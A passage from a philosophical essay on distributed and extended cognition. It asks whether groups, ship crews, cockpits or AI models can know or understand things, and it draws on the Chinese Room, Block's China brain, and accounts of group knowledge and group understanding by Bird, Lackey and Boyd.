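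Later defenders of the extended mind rely less on similarity. Hutchins (2013) recounts in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* that they now allow many relations between what is inside a person and what is outside. Blomberg says Clark stresses cases where practice has shaped a person's inner processes to depend on outside information being available. On this version, a notebook need not behave like a memory, so the memory experiments are no longer an objection. But Otto's case persuaded people because it resembled Inga's, and without that resemblance defenders need another reason to call the notebook a part of him. Rupert can describe even the closest cooperation between a person and a tool as embedding, and his view seems to work just as well for predicting what people learn, forget and do.

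### Four people and a piano

Another person can do for someone what the notebook does for Otto. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name, and his wife Nell, who rarely forgot one and recognised people for him. They suggest that in such a marriage one partner's beliefs could be partly in the other's head. This would still be an extended mind centred on one person, and would be a group mind only if the couple knew the names as a couple.

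In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig examines an argument for group minds modeled on the parity principle. His main target is a 2010 paper by Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone. In one of their examples, a group assembles a radio. Each member remembers some of the steps and knows whom to ask about others, so the group can finish a job that no member could do alone. If one person did all this, everyone would say that the person remembered how to build a radio. According to the argument, the group also remembers, because it does the same thing.

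Ludwig answers with the example of some people lifting a piano. A person who lifted it alone would be the agent who lifted it, meaning the one who did it. It does not follow that when four people lift it together, there is a fifth agent with enormous muscles. The sentence "We lifted a piano" has two readings. Let x stand for any of the people and e for an event in which a piano goes up:

- Separately: for every x there is an e such that x is an agent of e.
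- Together: there is an e such that every x is an agent of e.

The two readings differ only in the order of "every" and "there is". The second describes one lifting with four agents. Ludwig analyses "We solved the crossword" in the same way, as one solving to which each of us intentionally contributed. The analysis is the same even if no member could have solved it alone. He imagines three people who work on a problem one after another, each for a lifetime, until the last one solves it. They solved it between them, but they were never alive at the same time, so they could not have formed a single thinker.

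He also argues that the parity principle cannot settle whether a group thinks. If "the same process" means only that the same information goes in and the same answer comes out, the principle is false, because whether a system is thinking depends partly on how it gets its answer. If it means that the steps are the same too, applying the principle to a group requires imagining several agents inside one skull, sending each other messages. Anyone who doubted that the group was thinking would have the same doubt about what was happening in the skull.

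Ludwig claims that the known cases of people solving problems together give no reason to believe in a group mind, because the members' own knowledge and actions already explain the result. He does not claim that a group mind is impossible.

### The navigation team as a test

Ludwig doesn't discuss navigation, but his analysis fits an ordinary position fix. The bearing takers, recorder and plotter are all agents of a single event, the fixing of the ship's position. "The team fixed the position" is therefore true without there being any thinker beyond the team's members. The parity principle adds little here, because a short computer program could take three bearings and return a position, and few people would call it a thinker for that reason alone.

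The loss of the gyrocompass is a harder case, because Hutchins says that the organisation discovered how to share out the calculations before its members did. Ludwig discusses a similar case, an experiment with an online game in which each player in a group chose a number and the numbers had to add up to an unknown target. After each round, the players saw one another's numbers and learned either how far off the total was or only whether it was too high or too low. Groups improved over repeated games, partly because some players settled into changing their numbers a lot and others hardly at all. Ludwig says that if the players really improved without trying to, they got better at the task but did not learn how to do it better. By the same reasoning, the *Palau*'s team improved before anyone discovered anything. This seems the better description, because discovering a solution normally involves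 recognising it as one. But Hutchins can still explain the improvement by who was waiting for whom, which is a fact about the team that nobody had planned.

The team is also a poor example of an extended mind. The plotter can easily get bearings from the log, but somebody else wrote them there, and the plotter starts to doubt them when the three lines on the chart form a large triangle. Otto accepts what he reads in his notebook without question, but a plotter who did the same with the log would be a worse navigator.

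Blomberg tests the team against Hutchins's own rule for drawing boundaries, which is to put them where little information crosses. The bearing takers speak to the recorder over a telephone line, a few digits at a time, so the rule seems to divide the team into several smaller units. Blomberg concludes that one must show that a whole crew is some kind of agent before treating it as a cognitive system, and that evidence of individual minds extending into tools cannot show this. He tentatively suggests looking for representations that a system uses in its computations but that none of its members uses as representations. The *Palau* offers no obvious example, because somebody on the bridge treats each number and line as a representation.

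### Cognition without a further knower

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepts only part of Hutchins's view. In *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2006), he treats the Hubble Space Telescope, with its instruments and staff, as a distributed cognitive system, but holds that the people are the only agents in it. As Blomberg explains, Giere counts a system as cognitive if it produces knowledge, and the navigation team does so whenever it fixes the ship's position. On this view, the knowledge is in the plotter's head, and perhaps in one or two other people's, but not in the chart or the team as a whole.

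Giere calls some systems cognitive but denies that they know anything, which may sound odd. He argues that "cognition" is mainly a specialists' word, which researchers are free to define as they find useful, whereas "know" and "remember" are everyday words with a settled use. Blomberg does not object in principle, but notes that the new definition may be redundant because social scientists already have ways of studying organisations.

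In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (2008), Giere likewise rejects a proposal to share moral responsibility between people and the objects they use. He argues that an object is not responsible for a harm just because the harm could not have happened without it. If a ship ran aground after its gyrocompass failed, an inquiry might list the gyrocompass among the causes, but only people could have neglected a duty.

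Hutchins, writing two years before Ludwig, keeps more of the cognitive vocabulary but makes a more modest claim for the approach as a whole. He says that distributed cognition is a way of looking at things, so no experiment could prove or disprove it. It also doesn't assume that a cognitive system has a centre. Kiverstein and Newsome (2012), in *Socially distributed cognitive agency*, identify this as a disagreement with Clark, who holds that an extended system always centres on a living organism.

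Hutchins proposes that researchers look beyond a single person or crew to the "cultural ecosystem", the practices that support one another and make particular ways of thinking possible. His example is a queue. People's order in the line shows who arrived first, so nobody has to memorise it, and it updates when someone leaves. This works only because people know how to see a line as a queue, which ropes, counters and words like "next" help them do. People use a similar skill to read a list or a dial, when they run their eyes along a line in a set direction.

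The same approach can explain what a crew does from moment to moment. Hutchins and his colleagues tracked the eyes of two pilots in a Boeing 787 simulator as they entered a route into the flight computer. While the first officer read the name of the next point aloud from a chart, the captain was already looking at the blank space on the display where it had to go. The pilots' shared ways of reading charts and lists help explain this coordination without assuming any mind beyond their own two.

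Ludwig's objection does not apply to this version of distributed cognition, because it is a way of looking at a crew and does not imply that the crew is a thinker. For the same reason, this version does not support the claim that a crew knows things in its own right. Hutchins's earlier claim that cockpits and ships literally remember holds only if "remember" means storing information and using it later. Ludwig would call that trivial as a claim about minds, but it still helps explain how the speeds stay available to the pilots during an approach.

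Rejecting the group mind therefore leaves most of the ship and cockpit studies intact. To explain a performance, researchers may have to study a different unit from the one that does the thinking. Rupert similarly argues that nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Likewise, a researcher may have to study the whole bridge to explain which errors the team catches, even if only the sailors know anything.

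The difference shows when equipment records information that nobody sees. Suppose a depth instrument records that the water is getting shallower, and nobody looks at it before the ship touches bottom. Someone who believes in a group mind might say the team knew about the danger and failed to act. If only people know things, nobody knew, and the questions for the inquiry are who should have looked and why the procedure did not ensure that they did.

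## What understanding requires beyond correct processing

If a sailor had looked at the depth instrument in time and called out the reading, everyone on the bridge would have known the water was getting shallower, but they might not have understood why. The tide could have been lower than they thought, or the ship could have been off its plotted course, and a crew that cannot tell which may respond wrongly.

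Philosophers have no agreed theory of what understanding takes. *Group Understanding*, a paper on whether groups can have it, starts from a minimal conception with three conditions. To understand why something is so, one must:

- represent the fact and the reasons for it
- get it right, so that the representation matches reality
- grasp how the reasons support the fact.

All three conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. Understanding also comes in degrees, because a person can see more or fewer of the reasons and the connections between them.

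A hypothetical web server illustrates the conditions. It runs 100 programs, called workers, that each handle one customer request at a time. Each request takes 0.2 seconds, so the server can finish 500 a second. During a sale, 600 requests arrive every second, and the queue grows by 100 a second. After 50 seconds it holds 5,000 requests, so a new request must wait ten seconds, which is when customers' browsers give up. The abandoned requests stay in the queue, and from then on the server works at full speed on requests from customers who have already left. Customers see only errors, although no part of the server has failed.

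An engineer who wrongly blames an attack for the failure does not understand it, even if the explanation is coherent. But the correct explanation also contains a simplification, because real requests do not all take exactly 0.2 seconds. Some philosophers conclude that understanding need not be accurate. Others reply that when a simplification helps, its inaccuracy is never the reason. The reply seems right here, since the explanation works as long as the average is 0.2 seconds.

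### Six abilities

Grasping is the condition philosophers dispute most. Alison Hills describes it as a kind of control over a fact and the reasons for it, made up of some or all of six abilities. In the table, the fact is that customers see errors during the sale, and the reason is that requests arrive faster than the server can finish them.

| Ability | What an engineer with this ability can do |
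|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of the fact | Follow a colleague who describes how the queue grew |
| Explain the fact in one's own words | Tell the shop's manager why customers saw errors when no part had failed |
| Infer the fact from the reason | Predict the errors on hearing that 600 requests a second will arrive |
| Infer a similar fact from a similar reason | Predict errors at only 400 requests a second if a slow database makes each one take 0.3 seconds, because the server can then finish only about 333 |
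| Given the fact, find the reason | See the errors during the sale and trace them to the queue |
| Given a similar fact, find its reason | See errors on a quiet morning, with 200 requests a second and all workers running, and work out that each request must be taking more than half a second |

The abilities that involve similar cases distinguish understanding from memory most clearly. An engineer who has only memorized the rule "above 500 requests a second, add another server" will keep the site running during a sale, but will be baffled when the server fails at 400.

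Another philosopher, Kareem Khalifa, stresses the ability to judge between rival explanations. Suppose a colleague blames a faulty network cable. An engineer who understands the queue can point out that restarting the server stops the errors for just under a minute. That is about how long an empty queue takes to refill, and a restart would not fix a cable.

### Abilities or the state behind them

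Understanding might consist of these abilities, or they might only be signs of it. Delarivière (2020) argues in *Collective Understanding* that to understand something is to have enough of the abilities appropriate to it. The rival view is that understanding is a mental state, such as having the right picture in mind, that produces the abilities.

Delarivière has two main objections to the rival view. One is that nobody can look into another person's mind, so on that view nobody could tell whether Euclid understood geometry. The other is that the only way to identify the right mental state for understanding, for example, why the square root of 2 is irrational seems to be to ask what it enables a person to do. If a brilliant mathematician turned out to picture the proof in some unheard-of way, people would accept the new picture rather than decide that the mathematician had never understood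 the proof.

A person can also give a correct answer by luck or by rote, which may suggest that understanding lies behind what people do. Delarivière replies that rote learning provides too few abilities to count as understanding. Someone who has memorised an answer usually cannot rephrase it, apply it or say what would have happened if things had been different.

In 2026, Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, compared the two views using a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for certain times. EQUATION calculates

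d = ½gt²

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Yet EQUATION seems to have the better claim to understand falling objects. People who look for an internal state can point to the formula, which connects time with distance. People who look for abilities can ask about 1.5 seconds, a time for which LOOK-UP has no entry. EQUATION answers 11 metres.

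Both views can therefore explain what is wrong with LOOK-UP, but each has a weakness. A correct internal model contributes little to understanding if it has no effect on behaviour. As Chen and colleagues note, people would hesitate to say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if scientists found the law encoded in that person's brain. Tests of ability cover only a finite number of cases, and looking inside a system can give a reason to expect success or failure in the rest.

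Delarivière's point about privacy is also weaker for a computer program, because researchers can record its internal states, though they often struggle to interpret them. The other objection applies to programs as much as to people, because researchers have to ask what a program's internal states help it do in order to decide which ones matter.

Whether a system of people and tools is a candidate for understanding depends largely on which of the two views is right. If understanding is a set of abilities, the shop's six engineers are a candidate together with their records and agents, since between them they could explain the double refunds and prevent more. Delarivière thinks it is uncontroversial that groups have abilities, and that the hard question is whether these belong to the group or to its members. If understanding is a mental state, only something with a mind can have it, and Ludwig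 found no reason to think that groups have minds. The only candidates would then be the individual engineers and perhaps the agents.

Chen and colleagues describe an internal model that need not be mental, and they allow that a "distributed system", such as a person and an AI model together, may understand. An office-wall diagram of the payment system might then be part of the team's internal model. A defender of this view would still have to show that a group can grasp a connection that none of its members grasps.

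### Explanation, command of a subject and practical mastery

Hills's list concerns understanding why a particular thing happens. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025) distinguishes this explanatory understanding from two other kinds. Objectual understanding is command of a whole subject, which requires seeing how enough of its parts fit together. Pragmatic understanding is practical mastery. One engineer may be able to explain last night's failure, another may know how queues, databases and networks affect each other in general, and a third may be good at keeping a struggling server running during a sale.

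Philosophers disagree about practical mastery much as they do about explanation. Some identify it with abilities, but John Bengson, who named this kind of understanding, requires an intellectual grasp of a method, including how each step leads to the next. Stuart takes a middle position and requires skills, which are abilities that people learn through practice and can control. Spotting a tumour on an X-ray is a skill because it takes training, unlike good eyesight, which is an ability but not an achievement.

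Stuart argues against Bengson that mastery often comes before any grasp of the method. A four-year study of ecologists found that they often developed their skills before anyone had made the methods explicit. The *Palau*'s navigation team likewise settled into an efficient way of dividing the bearing calculations before its members recognised what they had done, if they ever did.

The cockpit is mainly an example of practical mastery, because pilots can use the speed markers well without being able to explain the speeds, let alone the aerodynamics behind them. Pilots who can explain the speeds gained that understanding from training, not from the markers.

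It is doubtful whether the whole cockpit, including its equipment, has even this practical understanding. On Stuart's account, whoever has it must be responsible for having acquired the skills, and a dial is not. Stuart allows that communities as well as individuals can gain skills, so two pilots might have some of them jointly. But he argues that no current or near-future AI algorithm can itself have pragmatic understanding.

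### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes the best-known argument that correct processing is never enough for understanding. It disputes the claim, held by some researchers, that programs like one written by Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he leaves angrily without paying. People who are asked whether he ate it say no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give such answers too, using stored information about restaurants.

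Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in stories and questions written in Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in return, and he identifies all the symbols purely by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, and answers those equally well, but only in English does he know that he is writing about hamburgers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sums up the reasoning in roughly this way:

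1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough.

The most common reply, known as the "systems reply", is that Searle is only one part of the system that runs the program, along with the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. On this view, the system as a whole understands Chinese.

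Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* compares this with Otto, who replaces a lost memory by moving information out of his head and into a notebook. If location makes no difference, Searle should gain whatever understanding the room had by moving everything into his head.

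Several philosophers deny that memorising the system would turn Searle into it. David Cole and Ned Block think the result would be more like two people in one head, one who knows only English and one who knows only Chinese. Jack Copeland points out that parts of a person can do things that the person cannot. When someone runs to catch a cricket ball, part of their brain may be solving equations they have never heard of.

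Cole also asks what would happen if the people outside wrote, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not be about Searle or express his beliefs. If anyone understood the questions, it would be a separate mind created by the running program. This is the "virtual mind" reply, which differs from the systems reply because the new mind is neither Searle nor the whole system.

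Searle considered and rejected a version of the two-minds idea. He says the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that handles Chinese knows only which shape follows which. He accuses his opponents of assuming what they need to prove, namely that anything that gives the right answers and runs the right program must understand.

The rejoinders show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not rule out that something else in his head understands it, but they give no independent reason to think that anything does. People who equate understanding with abilities already have such a reason, because the room could pass any test of Chinese conversation, but Searle rejects that standard.

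The argument is weaker when applied to a ship's crew. The Chinese symbols mean nothing to the only person in the room, but the plotter on the *Palau* knows that 257 is a direction, and the navigator knows how the directions determine a position. A sailor who learned every post and did all the work would understand how to fix a position.

### A nation that runs a mind

Other thought experiments replace the man in the room with a crowd. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a Russian story from 1961 in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each student does small calculations on numbers from a neighbour and passes on the results. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

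Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), uses a larger crowd to argue against functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the part it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. One version describes a mind by a table of rules. A drinks machine that charges ten cents can follow such a table with only two states, waiting for ten cents and waiting for the last five. If it receives five cents in the second state, it releases a drink and returns to the first.

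Block imagines a much larger table that describes a person. A billion people in China each take one line, such as "if the sign shows G and this light comes on, press that button and change the sign to M". Satellites display the sign, and radios connect the people to an artificial body. For an hour, the nation and the body together follow the same table as the person. In later retellings, the citizens telephone one another in the same pattern as neurons firing in a brain.

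Functionalists would have to say that the nation has whatever mental states the person has, including pain. Block finds this very doubtful, especially for felt experience. But the example is much weaker evidence about understanding, and Block was among the first to defend the systems reply to Searle.

Block also warns that intuitions about such cases are unreliable, and describes a case that prompts the opposite intuition. A traveller settles in a region where tiny people fly spaceships that imitate the particles of ordinary matter. By eating and breathing there, the traveller gradually comes to be made of these ships, but presumably thinks and feels as before. So a whole can have a mind even when its parts have minds of their own.

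The students don't need to know any Portuguese, and Block's citizens don't need to know whose mind they are running. Unlike either crowd, a navigation team relies in large part on the sailors' knowledge of one another's jobs to catch its mistakes.

### Whether AI models understand

Language models have made the Chinese Room a practical question. Rapaport (2025) reports in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that some people believe these models have passed Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. Some of them conclude that the models show signs of thinking. Others accept that the models pass but, in line with Searle's argument, deny that they are intelligent. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* goes further than most and argues that the models fatally undermine Searle's argument.

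The dispute remains open in 2026, partly because the two sides mean different things by "understand". In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) finds that they largely talk past each other. One side asks how the models could do so much without understanding, and the other asks how they could fail at easy tasks if they had any understanding. Freeborn studies neural networks in general, which include language models. On his account, a network understands some property of a thing if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects reliably to the thing and supports good predictions.

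Freeborn argues that networks often do understand by this standard, but in a "fractured" way. Their competence tends to consist of many pieces that each work locally, rather than the few general principles a scientist would want. He leaves language models for separate treatment, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

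Some of the evidence comes from inside the networks. Chen and colleagues describe a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity, which suggests it had learned more than which move tends to follow which. Another model, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. A network's ability to memorise does not show that it only memorises. Freeborn recounts 2017 experiments in which networks learned random labels perfectly, which they could do only by rote. The same kind of network also did well on new examples when the labels were real.

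Suppose an AI agent correctly explains why the web server failed. People with different accounts of understanding would look for different further evidence:

- **Abilities.** They would give the agent unfamiliar failures and altered numbers, and see whether it could still predict and explain. A high exam score is weaker evidence. GPT-4, by now an old model, scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Chen and colleagues point out that the skills which usually accompany such a score in a person may be missing in a model.
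- **An internal model.** They would check whether something inside the agent represents the queue and whether the agent uses it to reach the answer. A correct answer alone would be indirect evidence.
- **The right history.** They would ask how the agent's words are connected to real servers. Some philosophers think it is enough that the model learned from texts by people who had dealt with the things described. Critics also require senses and movement, or an intention to communicate.
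- **Experience.** They would want to know whether there is anything it is like to be the agent, for which no accepted measure exists.

Better performance counts directly in favour of understanding only on the ability account. On that account, an agent that can diagnose and explain server failures it has never seen before already understands something about servers, and the remaining question is how much. This would not persuade Searle, who holds that a machine could understand only if it had causal powers equal to those of a brain, and that no program provides these by itself.

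This dispute also applies to any combination that includes an AI model. The shop's engineers may each know one of the facts that explain why double refunds could return with a new bank, while only the agent connects all of them. If abilities are enough for understanding, at least the agent already understands the connection. If Searle is right, nobody understands it until an engineer reads and grasps the agent's explanation.

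## Whether a group can understand what no member understands

In 1983, 99 physicists published a paper of less than four pages on how often high-energy light produces "charmed" particles, which decay almost at once. Hardwig (1985) describes the work in *Epistemic Dependence*. About 50 physicists collected the data. The team then split into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 promising events and found 47 in which charmed particles appeared. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data.

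Nobody could have done all this alone, and many of the authors did not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All ninety-nine were experimenters, who could not have revised the theory if the result had required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

Hardwig's name for this situation is epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief on the strength of work by others that one cannot check oneself. He reduces it to a chain of five people, which might look like this, with invented details:

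- Ana has tested the camera and knows that it can show very short tracks.
- Ben has measured the beam and knows how strong it is.
- Cara takes Ana's word about the camera. She knows that if it works, 47 of the tracks come from charmed particles.
- Dan takes Ben's word about the beam and Cara's about the tracks. He knows how to calculate the rate from the two.
- Eve takes Dan's word for the rate.

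Hardwig is unwilling to say that none of them knows the rate, because most scientific research would then fail to produce knowledge. One possibility is that Dan and Eve know it, which would mean that people can know things partly on trust, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. The other is that the five know it only as a community, so that Dan may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suggests that the second may be easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that a knower must understand a claim and have the evidence for it.

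The dilemma is worse for understanding. Eve can take the rate from Dan on trust, but she still can't say how the result would change if the camera missed half the tracks. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can gain understanding by taking someone else's word. If that isn't possible, and nobody can master every job in the chain, then either the community understands the result or nobody does.

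### Results that nobody remembers

Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science, argues that a scientific community can know something even if none of its members does. Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* defends this view and sets out conditions for such knowledge. The result must be true and within reach of the relevant scientists. The community must also have ways to filter out false results and use its results to guide action or further research.

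Bird illustrates the view with two invented scientists. Dr Q makes a discovery, hides the results and dies. She knew something that the scientific community did not. Dr N publishes her discovery in a reputable journal, but after her death everyone forgets it. According to Bird, the community still knows what Dr N found, because any scientist can look it up.

A field qualifies only if its members' work fits together closely enough. Bird's main example is semiconductor physics. *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?* suggests that some specialist communities in philosophy ought to meet his standard but do not yet seem to.

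Jennifer Lackey, who works on the theory of knowledge, objects that a community could not act on such knowledge, because a group acts only through its members. If nobody is aware of Dr N's result, a regulator who approves a drug that depends on it is right only by luck. Lackey compares the community to someone with an unopened letter on the desk in which a friend confesses to a crime. This person is in a position to know about the crime but does not know yet.

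Povich replies by imagining two reliable automated systems. One searches old journals for results that meet the community's standards and finds Dr N's result. The other uses that result to recommend a drug, and an official who has never heard of the result clicks "approve". Povich holds that the community has then acted on what it knows. He thinks the comparison with the letter assumes the point in dispute. He compares Dr N's paper to a memory that a person has but is not recalling.

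The imagined systems are a fair answer to the objection about luck, because the result now helps to cause the decision. They do much less to show that the group understands the result. The official cannot explain why the drug works or predict when it would fail, and no colleague can either until somebody reads the paper. Bird's conditions require a result to be true, available and useful, but do not require anyone to grasp the reasons for it.

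Bird has another example in which nobody forgets anything. NASA divides the work of building a space shuttle among specialists in software, fuel, the fuselage and so on, none of whom knows anything about the others' tasks. Habgood-Coote, in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, cites a survey that gave 116 people a similar case and asked how far they agreed with three statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 6.5 for the statement that the group knew how to do the job, 3.1 for the statement that any member did, and 1.7 for the statement that each member did. The survey is good evidence of how people talk, though they may not mean it literally.

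Habgood-Coote proposes that a group knows an answer if its members know the parts and the group can act on the whole answer. For example, some scouts want to know whether a cycle path is free of litter. Each searches one stretch and finds no litter. Habgood-Coote says the scouts as a group know the path is clean before they have shared their results, although no single scout does.

The scouts' findings only need adding up, because a path is clean if every stretch of it is clean. Explanations are rarely like this; someone could list every fact behind the shop's double refunds without seeing how the bank's delay and the program's thirty-second wait together caused them. So the members of a group may know all the facts between them and the group may still not understand the result.

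Other philosophers tie group knowledge more closely to the members than Bird does. In *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, Kallestrup (2022) argues that some group knowledge goes beyond what any member knows, but that all of it depends on the members' own states and the relations between them. He also limits group knowledge to groups with roles and shared aims, which would include the shop's six engineers but not the British electorate. Jeroen de Ridder calls scientific knowledge collective when scientists depend on one another so strongly that only a group can justify a claim.

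### Adding up what the members understand

Kenneth Boyd, who wrote *Group Understanding*, extends this debate from knowledge to understanding. He compares two accounts:

- **Deflationary:** a group understands something if and only if all or most of its members understand it.
- **Inflationary:** whether a group understands something does not depend solely on whether its members understand it.

Boyd argues against the deflationary account, which seems safer because it credits the group with nothing that its members lack. The argument begins with two historians, Celine and Tamika, who disagree about why Rome fell. Celine blames invading tribes and Tamika blames corrupt government. In the example, either cause would have been enough by itself, so each historian is partly right and understands the fall to some degree. The deflationary account therefore implies that the pair understands it too.

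Boyd denies this. Someone who asked the two historians together why Rome fell would get no consistent explanation, and the two could not agree on any lesson for other empires. A deflationist might answer that a visitor who listened to both would learn more than from either alone. But then the visitor puts the two causes together, while each historian still rejects half of the correct explanation.

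Lackey describes a similar problem for justified belief in The Philosophers' Magazine. All 99 guards at a prison have good reason to think that exactly one of three inmates is planning an escape. A third of them suspect Alan, a third Bart and a third Chris. By majority vote, the guards believe 99 to 0 that someone is planning an escape, but they also believe 66 to 33 that it isn't Alan, and by the same margin that it isn't Bart and that it isn't Chris. So the group believes both that someone is planning an escape and that no one is. Lackey concludes that the members' reasons must fit together before the group can have a justified belief.

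Boyd's other objection is that there is more than one reasonable way to count. His example is a table of three members and their beliefs. Suppose they are inspectors who have to explain why a warehouse roof fell in, and that the true cause was heavy snow on a rusted beam:

| Belief | Inspector A | Inspector B | Inspector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roof fell in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The snow was heavy | Yes | No | Yes |
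| The beam was rusted | No | Yes | Yes |
| It fell in because of the snow | Yes | No | Yes |
| It fell in because of the rust | No | Yes | Yes |
| It fell in because of both | No | No | Yes |

If the inspectors vote on the complete explanation, only C accepts it, so the group does not. If they vote on one statement at a time, each of the first five gets at least two votes. The group then accepts that the roof fell because of the snow and that it fell because of the rust, which commits it to the complete explanation. The philosopher Philip Pettit had found the same problem in combining individual beliefs. Boyd regards both methods as plausible and leaves the choice between them to the deflationist.

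The vote on the complete explanation seems the better guide to understanding, because only C grasps how snow and rust acted together. Voting on single statements can credit a group with an explanation that nobody has thought of. If C left and the new inspector accepted the first five statements but had never put them together, the result would be the same.

### Grasping together

An inflationary account does not have to choose a way of counting, but it has to explain where the group's understanding comes from. The members might create it by agreement. In Margaret Gilbert's theory of group belief, the best-known inflationary one, a group believes what its members jointly commit to accepting. Lackey shows the danger of extending this theory to a group's reasons. Every member of a tobacco company might know the evidence that smoking causes cancer, yet refuse for financial reasons to accept it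 on the company's behalf. On this view, the company would then have no reason to print warnings on its packets, which Lackey finds absurd. Agreement alone could not produce understanding either, because understanding has to match the facts.

Boyd thinks grasping is the main difficulty, and calls it the problem of distributed grasping. Several people can easily hold different pieces of information, but it is hard to see how they could grasp a connection between the pieces if none of them does. He starts with the literal meaning of "grasp". A man has fallen into a river, and a friend throws him a rope. The current is too strong for any one person to hold the rope alone, so three others join the friend and together they pull the man out.

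The four succeed because they pull towards the same end and each recognises needing the rest. Boyd calls the corresponding relation in thinking mutual reliance. On his account, a group grasps how a fact depends on its reasons if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The fact and the reasons are represented somewhere in the group.
2. The members rely on one another to understand the fact, so that each contributes to that goal and recognises being unable to reach it alone.

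Two invented car repair shops with equally good specialists show the difference this makes. At Dependable Autobody, each car passes from one specialist to the next in a fixed order, and each specialist trusts the others to have done their part. At Dysfunctional Autobody, the mechanics look at cars in no particular order and keep redoing each other's work. Both shops usually fix the cars, but Dysfunctional Autobody takes much longer.

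A car arrives at each shop with an odd noise caused by faulty brakes and bad alignment together. Both shops get rid of the noise. At Dependable, the brake specialist and the alignment specialist talk to each other, so the shop can tell the owner what caused the noise and when it might return. At Dysfunctional, nobody finds out that the two faults were connected. Boyd concludes that only the first shop understands the noise.

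The example is good evidence that communication matters, but weaker evidence that trust does, because the mechanics at Dysfunctional both distrust each other and barely talk. The sailors on the *Palau* constantly checked one another's work, which was how they caught their errors. A requirement of mutual reliance should therefore allow for checking, since it would otherwise exclude the navigation team.

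The reliance must also be mutual. In another version of the rescue, the friend on the bank is a bodybuilder who could pull the man out alone. Three others take hold of the rope to look helpful but do nothing. The bodybuilder grasps the rope, but the group does not. Likewise, if one student does an entire group project, that student may understand the subject, but the group doesn't.

Suppose, though, that all four rescuers are bodybuilders, or that all six of the shop's engineers understand the whole payment system. None of them needs the others, so Boyd's definition, taken literally, has the awkward consequence that the group grasps nothing even though every member grasps the whole. The natural fix is to count mutual reliance as one way for a group to grasp something and shared understanding among its members as another.

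In a large organisation, such as a laboratory studying how a virus copies itself, many people never deal with most of their colleagues. Boyd therefore requires only that the members of each smaller team rely on one another and that the teams rely on one another too.

#### Producing understanding and having it

Boyd argues that the understanding at Dependable belongs to the group, because it must belong to something and no mechanic understands how to fix a whole car. He adds that only the group can deal with every kind of fault, and that customers treat the shop, not any one mechanic, as the expert. A sceptic could say that the group only produces understanding that somebody else then has, as when a student asks ten scientists about a complicated subject and works out how their answers fit together. Boyd replies that nobody at Dependable is in the student's position.

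This reply is stronger for car repair as a whole than for the noise. Once the two specialists have talked, each probably understands why the car was noisy and could explain it to the owner, whereas nobody understands the whole trade. But even for the whole trade, the argument assumes that an understanding of the whole exists. The mechanics might each understand their own part and pass the car along successfully without any person or group understanding the whole.

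Ludwig's analysis of the people lifting a piano also applies to the rope, which only the four friends hold. Boyd's definition needs no extra being either, since it refers only to what the members hold and how they rely on each other. His account is modestly inflationary because it makes the group's understanding depend on more than how many members understand, but it does not require the group to have a mind.

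### Treating a group as one agent

Delarivière equates understanding with abilities and asks whose abilities account for a group's successes. He adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that something is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires is a good way to predict what it does. For example, a chess player can predict a computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its circuits. Delarivière applies the test to beliefs, aims of inquiry and ways of solving problems. In his view, a group understands as a group if it has the right abilities and if treating it as a single agent explains or predicts its behaviour better than treating its members separately.

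He tests the idea on imaginary groups that all do equally well in the same carefully designed exam. In the Composite Class, randomly chosen people, some of them experts, take turns adding their own answers. Parts of the completed exam show real understanding, but nobody could predict the next answer by asking what "the class" believes, and finding out whose turn it is would be much more useful.

The Expert Planet is at the other extreme. Each inhabitant does the job of one neuron in an expert's brain, and the planet fills in a vast exam paper with enormous hands. This resembles the nation in Block's thought experiment, but Delarivière draws the opposite conclusion. The inhabitants' own opinions about the exam would be useless for predicting the planet's answers. Anyone who treated the planet as a single expert could predict its answers as well as they could predict the human expert's. He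 argues that if the human expert understands the subject, sceptics need to say what the planet lacks.

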